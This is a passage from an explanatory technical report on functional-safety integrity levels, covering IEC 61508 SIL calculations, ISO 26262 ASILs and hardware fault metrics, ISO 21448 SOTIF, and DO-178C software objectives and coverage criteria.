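With a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), this gives 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. The full formula in IEC 61508 also includes repair time, but an eight-hour repair adds less than 10⁻⁵.

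The result depends as much on how often the owner tests the channel as on the equipment. If the owner tests the same channel every three years, its PFDavg rises to 1.3 × 10⁻², which is only SIL 1. To reach the SIL 3 band, the owner would have to test it about every twelve weeks.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), guidance from a cross-industry group, gives the example of a shutdown valve whose test checks that it closes but not that it seals. Leaks account for 15% of failures in the data for such valves, so the test finds at most 85%. If the remaining faults persist until an overhaul after ten years, the PFDavg of the single channel becomes

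0.85 × 4.4 × 10⁻³ + 0.15 × 4.4 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.03 × 10⁻²

and the channel drops to SIL 1 even with yearly tests.

The association also calculates the figure for a complete pressure-protection function, which has three pressure transmitters (two must agree), a duplicated controller, and two valves (either can stop the flow). The first calculation gives a risk reduction of 777. Adjusting the allowance for common-cause failures lowers this to 717, and also allowing for imperfect tests lowers it to 295. All three results are within SIL 2, but the last is about 38% of the first, even though the equipment is the same.

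In the first calculation, the valves contribute about 80% of the total failure probability. The controller, which runs the software that decides when to close the valves, contributes about 0.15%. It looks almost perfect because the calculation leaves out errors in that software.

For a function that operates continuously, a single channel's PFH is its rate of dangerous undetected failures, provided the system moves to a safe state whenever it detects a fault. The channel above therefore has a PFH of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1, even though it reached SIL 2 in the per-demand column with yearly tests. Yearly tests don't help here because a failure can cause harm immediately.

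A second channel would help a great deal if the two failed independently. With yearly tests, the rate at which both are failed together would be about λ²T, or 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is in the SIL 4 band. If 10% of failures disable both channels, the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. According to The 61508 Association, practitioners often take a conservative percentage from the standard without evaluating their own design. The percentage that dominates the result may therefore not have been examined closely.

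Owners are supposed to compare these predictions with experience. They record failures during operation, recalculate the PFDavg at regular intervals, and test more often or replace equipment if the result no longer meets the SIL.

### What a SIL requires besides the calculation

A low enough PFDavg or PFH is only the first of three requirements. The second is a set of architectural constraints, which specify how many faults each part of the function must tolerate. Lundteigen explains that industry wanted to limit reliance on the calculations, because an optimistic failure rate can make too simple a design look safe.

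The constraints depend on the safe failure fraction, which is the share of a device's failures that are either safe or detected by its self-checks. They also depend on how well engineers understand the device. A valve with known failure modes, predictable behaviour and enough failure data is type A. Anything that lacks one of these is type B, which usually includes controllers because nobody can list all the ways in which their software might behave. For type B devices, the highest permitted SIL is:

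| Safe failure fraction | No fault tolerated | One fault tolerated | Two faults tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

The pressure transmitters in the association's example have a safe failure fraction of about 72%. With yearly tests, one transmitter would have a PFDavg of about 2.2 × 10⁻³, which is low enough for SIL 2. But if it counts as type B, the table allows only SIL 1 for a single transmitter, so a SIL 2 function needs at least two.

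Manufacturers with extensive field data can use an alternative set of constraints that don't depend on the safe failure fraction and that allow a single device at SIL 2 when demands are rare. The standard doesn't define "extensive", but the certification company exida suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications. Manufacturers who take this route must also use failure rates high enough to allow for the uncertainty in the data.

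The third requirement, systematic capability, concerns mistakes in specification, design and software. It is a grade from SC 1 to SC 4 that expresses confidence that a component is sufficiently free of such mistakes for use at the corresponding SIL. The grade depends on how the manufacturer develops the component. For each SIL, long tables in the standard specify whether a technique is mandatory, highly recommended or recommended, and how thoroughly developers must apply it. Project management, for example, is mandatory at every level, but the required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4. Automated checking of error-prone programming languages becomes highly recommended only at SIL 3.

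These rules can restrict even individual programming constructs. In the safety manual for one of its controllers, the manufacturer ABB allows a step-by-step charting language only up to SIL 2. It allows a text-based language up to SIL 3, but without loops.

Although engineers generally can't quantify systematic failures, IEC 61508 allows a company to claim that a function achieves its target failure measure if the company has met all the requirements. For a SIL 3 function with a calculated PFDavg of 5 × 10⁻⁴, that figure therefore covers hardware failures, and the standard presumes that design errors are negligible by comparison. The requirements behind this presumption come from industrial experience and judgement, not from measurements of how many failures each technique prevents.

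### Why a SIL belongs to a function

Strictly speaking, only a complete safety function can have a SIL, although manufacturers advertise "SIL 3 transmitters" and independent bodies such as TÜV and exida issue SIL certificates for products. Under the draft third edition, engineers can apply the standard to part of a function, but the standard does not provide a final SIL statement for that part.

When a safety function fails if any of its parts fails, the parts' failure probabilities roughly add up. Suppose a sensor, a controller and a valve each have a PFDavg of 5 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. The function's PFDavg is then about 1.5 × 10⁻², which is only in the SIL 1 band.

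The figure for each part also depends on how often the owner tests it, which the manufacturer doesn't control. A very reliable sensor can still be wrong for the job. In Lundteigen's example, only one or two of the available principles for measuring level may give the true level in a particular tank. A product certificate shows that a component is suitable for functions up to a certain SIL if the buyer follows the manufacturer's safety manual. The buyer must still show that the complete function meets all three requirements.

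### The third edition

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from April 2010. National committees received a first draft of its replacement in October 2022 (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). A second draft went out for a vote in February 2025, and voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026. IEC appears not to have published the new edition by early December, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected date.

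According to IEC (2026), the new edition of Part 1 distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability (SC) a component has achieved. The new edition also sets rules for how independent a project's assessors must be and clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence. The software part extends the requirements for reusing existing software to SC 3 and SC 4 (IEC, 2026). The 2025 draft kept the limits of 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour.

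These changes will not all affect chemical companies at once, because plant owners mostly follow IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard. The IEC 61511 set that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition.

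## What do automotive integrity levels measure, and what do they leave out?

An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) is a rating of how strictly a carmaker must guard against a particular malfunction of a vehicle's electronics. ISO 26262 has four levels, from A (the least strict) to D. The FAA's limits depend only on how bad a failure would be, but a carmaker assigning an ASIL also considers how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter and whether the people involved could still avoid harm.

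### From a hazard to an ASIL

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) places this analysis in the concept phase, before engineers design the hardware. A team lists the ways in which a function could malfunction, combines each one with various driving situations, and rates every combination on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
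- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how much of its time the vehicle spends in the situation. E4 means more than 10% of driving time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E2 means less than 1%.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm by reacting in time. At C2, at least 90% of them could. At C3, fewer could.

The standard uses a lookup table to convert the three ratings into an ASIL, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a simpler way to get the same answer, which is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower or any rating is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL, and the carmaker's ordinary quality management ("QM") is enough.

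Suppose a fault could make a car brake fully on a motorway for no reason. A vehicle behind might hit it at high speed (S3), many cars spend more than a tenth of their time on motorways (E4), and neither the driver nor the people behind could do much about it (C3). The table shows this hazard and some variants, with illustrative ratings:

| Hazard | S | E | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
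| Full braking at motorway speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| The same, but a limiter keeps the braking gentle enough for most drivers behind to react | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| The same as the first, but the fault can occur only when the car is towing a trailer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Both restrictions together | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | A |

The team then writes a safety goal, such as "prevent unintended full braking", and gives it the highest ASIL found in any situation. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists typical ratings of ASIL D for an airbag that inflates without a crash, ASIL B for the loss of the brake lights, and ASIL A for the loss of both rear lights.

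### The hardware metrics

ISO (2018) explains that the ASIL determines which of the standard's requirements apply. Many of these concern the development process, but three set numerical targets for random hardware failures:

- The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average hourly probability that such failures violate the safety goal. Engineers usually state it in FIT, or failures per billion hours.
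- The single-point fault metric is the percentage of the hardware's failure rate that can't violate the safety goal without a further fault.
- The latent-fault metric concerns the failures that remain after removing those that violate the goal directly. It is the percentage of them that would not stay hidden.

The table combines PMHF targets from In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, single-point targets from the chip maker Infineon, and latent-fault targets from *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, a set of engineering notes:

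| ASIL | PMHF | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Below 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ per hour) | At least 99% | At least 90% | Required |
| C | Below 100 FIT (10⁻⁷ per hour) | At least 97% | At least 80% | Required |
| B | Below 100 FIT (10⁻⁷ per hour) | At least 90% | At least 60% | Recommended |
| A | None | None | None | None |

A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year accumulate 300 million hours. At 10 FIT, they would have three violations of a given safety goal every year.

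The "required" targets allow some flexibility. Infineon's reproduction of the standard shows that it calls its fault-metric values a "possible source" for the targets, so a team can justify others. ISO also lets a team replace the PMHF with a method that examines each hardware fault separately, without calculating a total.

Texas Instruments (2021) publishes figures for the TCAN1167-Q1, a chip that connects a control unit to a car's internal data network. Its safety-related failure rate is 19.08 FIT, and its PMHF is 3.67 FIT. Treating all of the 3.67 FIT as direct violations gives

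single-point fault metric = 1 − 3.67 ÷ 19.08 ≈ 81%

The company puts the latent-fault metric at about 90%. If this chip were the only hardware behind a safety goal, it would meet the PMHF and latent-fault targets for ASIL D, but its single-point fault metric would be too low even for ASIL B. Checks elsewhere in the car would have to catch about 95% of the 3.67 FIT to raise that metric to 99%.

A controller can also meet the percentage target but exceed the failure-rate limit. With a total failure rate of 2,000 FIT and a single-point fault metric of 99%, it would let through 20 FIT, twice the ASIL D limit. The percentage targets make designers build in checks even when their parts have very low predicted failure rates, much as IEC 61508's architectural constraints do. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* notes that the single-point metric closely resembles IEC 61508's safe failure fraction, except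 that it also counts as safe any fault that does harm only in combination with another.

That exception is probably why the standard needs the latent-fault metric. Renesas, another chip maker, gives the example of a clock and a monitor that checks it. Suppose each fails at 100 FIT and nothing detects a failed monitor during the car's 10,000 hours on the road. The chance that the monitor has already failed averages 10⁻⁷ × 10,000 ÷ 2, or 0.0005, so the clock fails without a working monitor at a rate of only 0.05 FIT. This adds so little to the PMHF that a designer who looked only at that number could leave every monitor in the car unchecked.

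The 2018 edition also relaxed the PMHF target for an "item" (the function under analysis, with all its hardware and software) made up of several systems. Automotive IQ's *ISO 26262*, written while that edition was in preparation, describes an increase of up to a factor of ten, and the published standard includes a worked budget for two systems. In the unintended braking example, one system might decide when to brake and another might operate the brakes. With the allowance, each could have 10 FIT, for a total of 20, instead of the two sharing 10. Aviation's limit for a failure condition has no such allowance.

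### Why an ASIL is not a failure rate

An ASIL letter can't be translated into a failure rate, because ASIL B and C have the same PMHF target and ASIL A has none. Even two ASIL D brake controllers with the same PMHF could have very different numbers of software errors. Engineers often talk about "ASIL D components" as if the letter stood for a measured reliability. In the presentation *Developments in ISO 26262*, Ward (2024), head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, observes that people use the term too readily without its context.

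ASILs also don't correspond directly to the SILs of IEC 61508. Judged by PMHF alone, ASIL D looks like SIL 4, but a single channel with very thorough self-checks can be enough for ASIL D, while IEC 61508's architectural constraints would limit the same channel to SIL 3. ASIL B and C would both fall in the SIL 3 band by their PMHF targets, although ISO 26262 doesn't require a PMHF for ASIL B.

SILs and ASILs are also derived differently. A SIL comes from the ratio between a hazard's estimated frequency and its tolerable frequency, but ISO 26262 requires neither number. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), the standard merges risk reduction and integrity into one step, determining an ASIL. There is therefore no table for converting a supplier's SIL 3 certificate into an ASIL, although the certificate is still useful evidence about the product.

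### Disputes over exposure and controllability

The exposure rating covers the driving situation but not how often the malfunction itself occurs. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) criticises this. Some of its cruise-control hazards were rated ASIL C, mostly because cars are so often on motorways and city roads, even though the events that trigger the hazards are rare. The paper warns that unnecessarily high ratings add cost and complexity.

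Part of this criticism misses the purpose of the rating. The ASIL is supposed to limit how often the malfunction happens, so a team that counted the malfunction's rarity in advance would get a weaker target by assuming the reliability it was meant to prove. The paper's criticism is stronger for situations that are themselves rare, such as driving fast on a city street. But a team can also lower the rating by defining situations too narrowly. "On a motorway" is E4, while "on a wet motorway with a lorry close behind" might be E2. If the team listed only the second, the rating for unintended full braking would drop from ASIL D to ASIL B with no change to the car.

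The exposure rating works especially badly for equipment used only in emergencies. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) analyses a system that swerves to avoid a crash or make it less severe. The situations in which it would act are so rare that even severe ones were rated ASIL A or QM, and the study concludes that these ratings can't be used to settle the system's safety goals. IEC 61508 could limit such a function's probability of failure per demand, but ISO 26262's PMHF is only an hourly figure.

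To rate controllability, analysts have to predict how people will behave, as Boeing did when it assumed how pilots would respond to MCAS. Carmakers can test these predictions with drivers, but analysts often rely on judgement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 hazard ratings from industrial projects, all concerning unintended drive torque. Two safety engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time. This is fairly reassuring, although the reviewers had first trained together on the definitions, and the figure covers all parts of the analysis, not just controllability.

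Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to nine language models, including GPT-5.5. The best result matched the engineers' ASIL in 53% of test cases, and misjudged controllability was one of the main causes of error. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly rated 41% of ASIL A to C hazards as QM, up from 15%.

Automation weakens the rating further because, as Automotive IQ points out, ISO 26262's risk model assumes that a driver is in the control loop. A hazard rated S3, E3 and C1 is ASIL A because almost any driver could deal with it. If nobody is driving and nobody else can prevent the harm, controllability becomes C3 and the hazard rises to ASIL C. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) suggests counting the automated system itself among those who can keep a situation under control. This makes sense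 if one part of the system can compensate for another, but the carmaker would then have to show that the two parts don't fail together.

### When nothing has malfunctioned

According to the scope of its hardware part, ISO 26262 "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems). Suppose a camera and its computer have a PMHF of 5 FIT, well within the ASIL D limit, but the neural network that interprets the images dangerously overlooks a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, even though every part works as built. The PMHF is still 5 FIT, although the network's dangerous errors occur at a rate equivalent to a million FIT, 200,000 times the hardware figure.

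A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases. ISO published it in June 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed. It uses ISO 26262's definition of a hazard but replaces the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", as *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) notes.

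The standard distinguishes two kinds of shortcoming. A performance insufficiency is a limit on the equipment's technical capability, and an insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for. Either can lie dormant until a "triggering condition" activates it. Putze and colleagues describe an automated car behind a lorry with a sheet of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can't detect the ice properly, which is a performance insufficiency, so the car doesn't keep a greater distance. If the ice then falls and the designers specified an evasive manoeuvre that doesn't work for falling loads, the flawed manoeuvre is an insufficiency of specification.

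For learned components, which standard applies depends partly on how the specification is worded. Putze and colleagues describe ISO 26262 as covering departures from the specification and ISO 21448 as covering risks in the specification itself. If a specification required a network to detect every pedestrian, each miss would be a departure and fall under ISO 26262. No developer could meet that requirement, so a realistic specification has to allow some misses, and those fall under ISO 21448.

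### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For a camera system, a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road might be a known hazardous scenario, while a pedestrian hidden behind a large sheet of cardboard they are carrying might be an unknown one until a test car encounters it. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the main aim is to make the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible.

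Developers can examine a known scenario and then improve the sensor, retrain the network or restrict where the system operates, but they can't do this for a scenario nobody has thought of. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard therefore calls for statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that the manufacturer must also keep monitoring the system after release, because some scenarios will appear only then.

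An acceptance criterion is the level of remaining risk at which the system may go into use. Developers convert it into validation targets that they can check in simulation, on a test track or on the road. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends separate targets for each class of scenario and includes hazards rated QM, for which ISO 26262 sets no hardware target.

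Unintended braking can illustrate the conversion. This time the hardware is sound, but the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Suppose the company accepts one resulting collision in ten million hours. If another vehicle is close behind in one case out of ten, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of ten such cases, then

10⁻⁷ collisions per hour ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵ false brakings per hour

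The system is therefore allowed to brake for no reason once in 100,000 hours. If that were the true rate, a test fleet would have only a 5% chance of driving 300,000 hours without a false braking, so doing so would be good evidence that the target is met. Testing for collisions directly would take a hundred times as long. The test is shorter only because of the two factors of 0.1, which are exposure and controllability expressed as probabilities instead of classes.

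Unlike the tables for ASILs and SILs, ISO 21448 gives no standard value for acceptable risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk. More fundamentally, Putze and colleagues find that several central definitions depend on the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither standard defines. ISO 21448 also applies "acceptance criterion" sometimes to harm and sometimes to hazards or behaviour. In the braking example, a limit on collisions and a limit on false brakings differ by a factor of a hundred, so a company and its assessor could both cite the standard and mean very different levels of safety. Putze and colleagues propose defining all these terms starting from harm, which would remove the ambiguity but still leave the company to choose the value for acceptable risk.

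These gaps matter because regulators already rely on ISO 21448. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in the standard. Putze and colleagues write that under German rules for autonomous vehicles, complying with it is sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

### The third edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force in December 2026, although ISO lists it as due for revision. National standards bodies are voting on a draft of the third edition. The twelve-week ballots on the hardware and supporting-processes parts opened on 14 October 2026 (ISO, 2026), so they should close in early January 2027. Ward expected publication in the last quarter of 2027, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) also gave 2027 as the earliest publication year.

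UL, a safety certification company, listed artificial intelligence among the topics that the new edition needs to cover. ISO also has a separate document for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. *Road vehicles*, a project listing from Germany's standards body, DIN, shows that Part 3, where carmakers determine the ASIL, will be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The draft hardware part still excludes nominal performance, so its failure-rate targets will not cover a fault-free camera system that fails to detect a pedestrian.

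## Why do the standards give software no failure rate?

When engineers divide a system's failure-rate target among its parts, they give a share only to the hardware. The software gets a level instead, which determines how rigorously its developers must work. In aviation, the severity of a failure condition determines both the numerical limit for the hardware and the rigour required for the software (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also give software a level instead of a failure rate, called a SIL and an ASIL respectively.

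Software can have a failure rate, but the rate is very hard to determine. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the usual contrast between random and systematic failures "very misleading" because it suggests that systematic failures don't need probabilities. The FAA accepts development assurance instead of a failure rate for a practical reason. Engineers traditionally found design errors through direct inspection and exhaustive testing, which may still work for simple systems. In complex systems, they often can't identify every possible system state, or they would need far too many tests.

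### Levels and objectives in DO-178C

Aviation's software standard is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, says in its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* that an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level. An objective is a result the developers have to demonstrate, such as that the requirements are accurate and consistent.

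The aircraft's safety assessment assigns the level, from A to E, according to the worst failure condition the software could cause or contribute to. The counts below come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which supplies software-testing tools. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the same totals for levels A to D.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
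|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

"With independence" means someone other than the developer must do the checking. Other published tables give 30, 18, 5 and 2 for this column. Each figure is three lower than Rapita's, possibly because Rapita also counts the three objectives for liaison with the certification authority.

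*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the reasoning behind each level. At level D, developers treat the program more or less as a black box. They show that its requirements agree with those of the aircraft system and that the finished program meets them on the computer that will run it. Level C more than doubles the number of objectives, because developers must also write detailed low-level requirements and check the source code against them. Level B adds seven objectives and increases the number that require independence by thirteen. Level A adds only two objectives, the coverage criterion MC/DC and a check of any machine code that the compiler produced without corresponding source code.

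Rapita's version of the table also has a column of failure rates, with 10⁻⁹ beside level A. That number is the limit for the failure condition, not a property of the software. DO-178C warns that developing software to a level does not give it a failure rate that safety analysts can use as they would a hardware failure rate.

### Requirement tracing and structural coverage

Tracing links each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Suppose an aeroplane has ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after landing to put more weight on the wheels. A system requirement might be that they never extend in flight. The developers turn this into a high-level requirement that the spoilers extend if the pilot has armed them and the landing gear on either side is carrying weight. A low-level requirement names the exact signals, and a line of code reads them. Reviewers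 follow these links in both directions to find missing functions, where a requirement has no code, and code with no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

Structural coverage is a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. For statement coverage, the tests must run every statement. For decision coverage, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds that the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. The spoiler decision has three conditions:

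armed AND (left gear loaded OR right gear loaded)

Four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Left gear loaded | Right gear loaded | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, so arming must have changed the result. In the same way, tests 1 and 3 isolate the left gear, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the right.

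Decision coverage would need only two tests, for example one with the spoilers armed and one with them unarmed, with both sides loaded each time. A program with "and" mistyped for "or" would pass both, but its spoilers would stay down if the aeroplane landed on one side first. Tests 1 and 4 would reveal the mistake.

MC/DC needs far fewer tests than trying every combination of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC may need as few as 11 tests. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

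This expensive testing has benefits beyond thoroughness. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that developers must write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are almost as detailed as the code. The process also exposes code that no requirement can make run, which might otherwise run unexpectedly in service.

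### Graded techniques in IEC 61508-3 and ISO 26262-6

DO-178C mostly leaves the choice of method to the developer. The software parts of the other two standards, IEC 61508-3 and ISO 26262-6, instead use graded lists of techniques, like those behind systematic capability. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique is expected to justify the decision. For structural coverage, the current editions follow nearly the same progression as DO-178C:

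| Coverage | DO-178C | IEC 61508-3 | ISO 26262-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Required at levels A to C | Highly recommended from SIL 2 | Highly recommended at ASIL A and B |
| Decisions or branches | Required at levels A and B | Highly recommended from SIL 3 | Highly recommended from ASIL B |
| MC/DC | Required at level A | Highly recommended at SIL 4 | Highly recommended at ASIL D |

At the other levels, IEC 61508-3 and ISO 26262-6 recommend these measures less strongly. ISO 26262-6 downgrades statement coverage at ASIL C and D, presumably because branch coverage already includes it. Similarly, for code reviews it highly recommends an informal walk-through at ASIL A, but a formal inspection instead from ASIL B upwards.

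### Does more rigour mean fewer failures?

The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is a hundred times stricter than the limit for a hazardous one, but level A has only two more objectives than level B. No calculation connects those two objectives, or all 71 at level A, with the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹. Rushby calls this a "conundrum" because the limits concern how often something fails, while the objectives concern whether the software is correct. Rushby raised the same question about IEC 61508 in slides from 2009.

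A process could remove many faults from software and barely change its failure rate. Littlewood reproduces figures that Adams published in 1984 on faults in large IBM systems. In one product, about a third of the faults were so hard to trigger that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. If each group of faults is weighted by how often it causes failures, that third accounts for less than 1% of the product's failures, and the most active 2% of faults account for about two thirds of the failures.

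One reason to trust level A software is its service record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software-based warning systems had also largely eliminated a type of accident that used to cause half of all aviation deaths, in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aeroplane into the ground.

The service record of aircraft software is not good enough to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby lists several incidents that involved software and one accident with serious injuries, on an Airbus A330 off Western Australia in 2008. The software involved had flown far less than a billion hours, so Rushby suggests that the failure rate of recent software may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. That rate is a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, though not every software failure is catastrophic.

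DO-178C alone does not explain the good record. Rushby also mentions thorough accident investigations, slow changes in aircraft design, and a small number of experienced companies with a strong safety culture. Some of these advantages were weakening as manufacturers outsourced more software to firms without that experience. A good record on one project is also hard to use as evidence for another. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that failure-free hours count as evidence only if the software is exactly the same version, the operating conditions match the intended use, and somebody would have noticed every failure.

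According to Rushby, essentially all of the failures that did occur came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. The later 737 MAX crashes fit this pattern, since MCAS moved the stabiliser as its designers had specified. DO-178C offers limited protection against such mistakes. Holloway and Graydon point out that it treats correct software as safe software, which is justified only if a separate safety process has produced the right requirements. If that process gets a requirement wrong, developers can meet all 71 objectives and still deliver a program that is dangerous because it follows the requirement.

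### Confidence that no faults remain

Rushby, drawing on earlier work by Littlewood and others, suggests why rigour might still justify trust. Reviewers and testers look for faults, and at the end of a good project they expect to find none. Their work gives them confidence that the software is "perfect", meaning that it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfection is stricter than correctness, because a program that manages fuel exactly as its requirements specify is still imperfect if those requirements can leave an engine without fuel. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but additional checks can make perfection more probable.

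This matches the form of aviation's target, because software without relevant faults is as safe on its hundred-millionth flight as on its first. Rushby and colleagues reason that if certifiers can be 99% confident that a program has no such faults, there is at least a 99% chance that no aeroplane of that type will ever suffer a failure from it. For the remaining 1%, they argue that when a new type enters service, certifiers need confidence only in a few aeroplanes over the next few months, and flight tests can provide some of it. Each further period without a failure then supports confidence in a larger fleet.

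The explanation is plausible, but it depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Rushby roughly estimates that level A software might have a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to check such figures, though they acknowledge that both have weaknesses. Researchers could count how many certified systems had never failed in service, or ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives and estimate how many might ever fail because of a particular kind of mistake.

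### Is the link unproven?

One expert quoted in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) calls belief in the effectiveness of DO-178C "superstition, not science or engineering". The paper describes traceability as a proxy for safety, so certifiers are checking something easier to see than safety itself.

Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C and its supporting documents rarely give a reason for an objective. The committee that wrote the standard had tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed about why, and they disagreed even more about why each objective belonged at a particular level.

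Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, tried to express the underlying claim as a theorem: if software conforms to the standard, then it is correct. She did not suggest that anyone could prove it. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), which draws on the experience of professional assessors, argues that there is little hope of determining at delivery whether a product is fit for safe use, and that only actual use can show this.

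The critics are right that nobody has established how much each objective reduces the failure rate. But "superstition" is too strong, because the same practices have accompanied decades of very safe flying. That record supports the claim that level A software seldom fails dangerously when experienced companies develop it, but it doesn't support a particular failure rate.

### The case for measuring where possible

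Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that leaving software out of the calculation can misdirect safety work. The paper's example is a system that fails if component C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B's failure probability is 10⁻² and C's is 10⁻⁵. Analysts often give A an absurdly low value, such as 10⁻³¹. Practically all the risk then seems to come from C, and making C ten times more reliable seems to make the whole system ten times safer.

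Now suppose the evidence justifies only 10⁻² for the software. A and B then fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁴, ten times the contribution of C, so the same improvement to C would reduce the total risk by only about 8%. A company that relied on the first calculation would spend its money in the wrong place, and might wrongly conclude that it had reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

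Even an estimate within a factor of ten would help, and Ashmore shows that one is sometimes attainable. Under certain assumptions, 4.61 million successful tests justify 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one input in a million. Small programs can do better, because they can be tested on every possible input. Ashmore's team built an automatic test system that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core computer could test them all in under four hours. But adding one 32-bit number would increase the time to nearly 1.8 million years.

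For a larger program that triggers a shutdown, engineers may still be able to test every input that should trigger it. They could then quantify failures to shut down, but would have to address unnecessary shutdowns separately. These methods also need an automatic way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and they cannot detect mistaken requirements. Ashmore accepts that the methods won't suit every program, so standards are unlikely to make them compulsory. Developers who do only what the standard requires may therefore miss measurements they could have made.

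### Written requirements and readable code

Much of DO-178C could apply to a learned component with little change. Developers can plan their work, control versions of the training data, record problems and have other people check the results. The code that runs a neural network is ordinary software, so they can trace and test it like any other.

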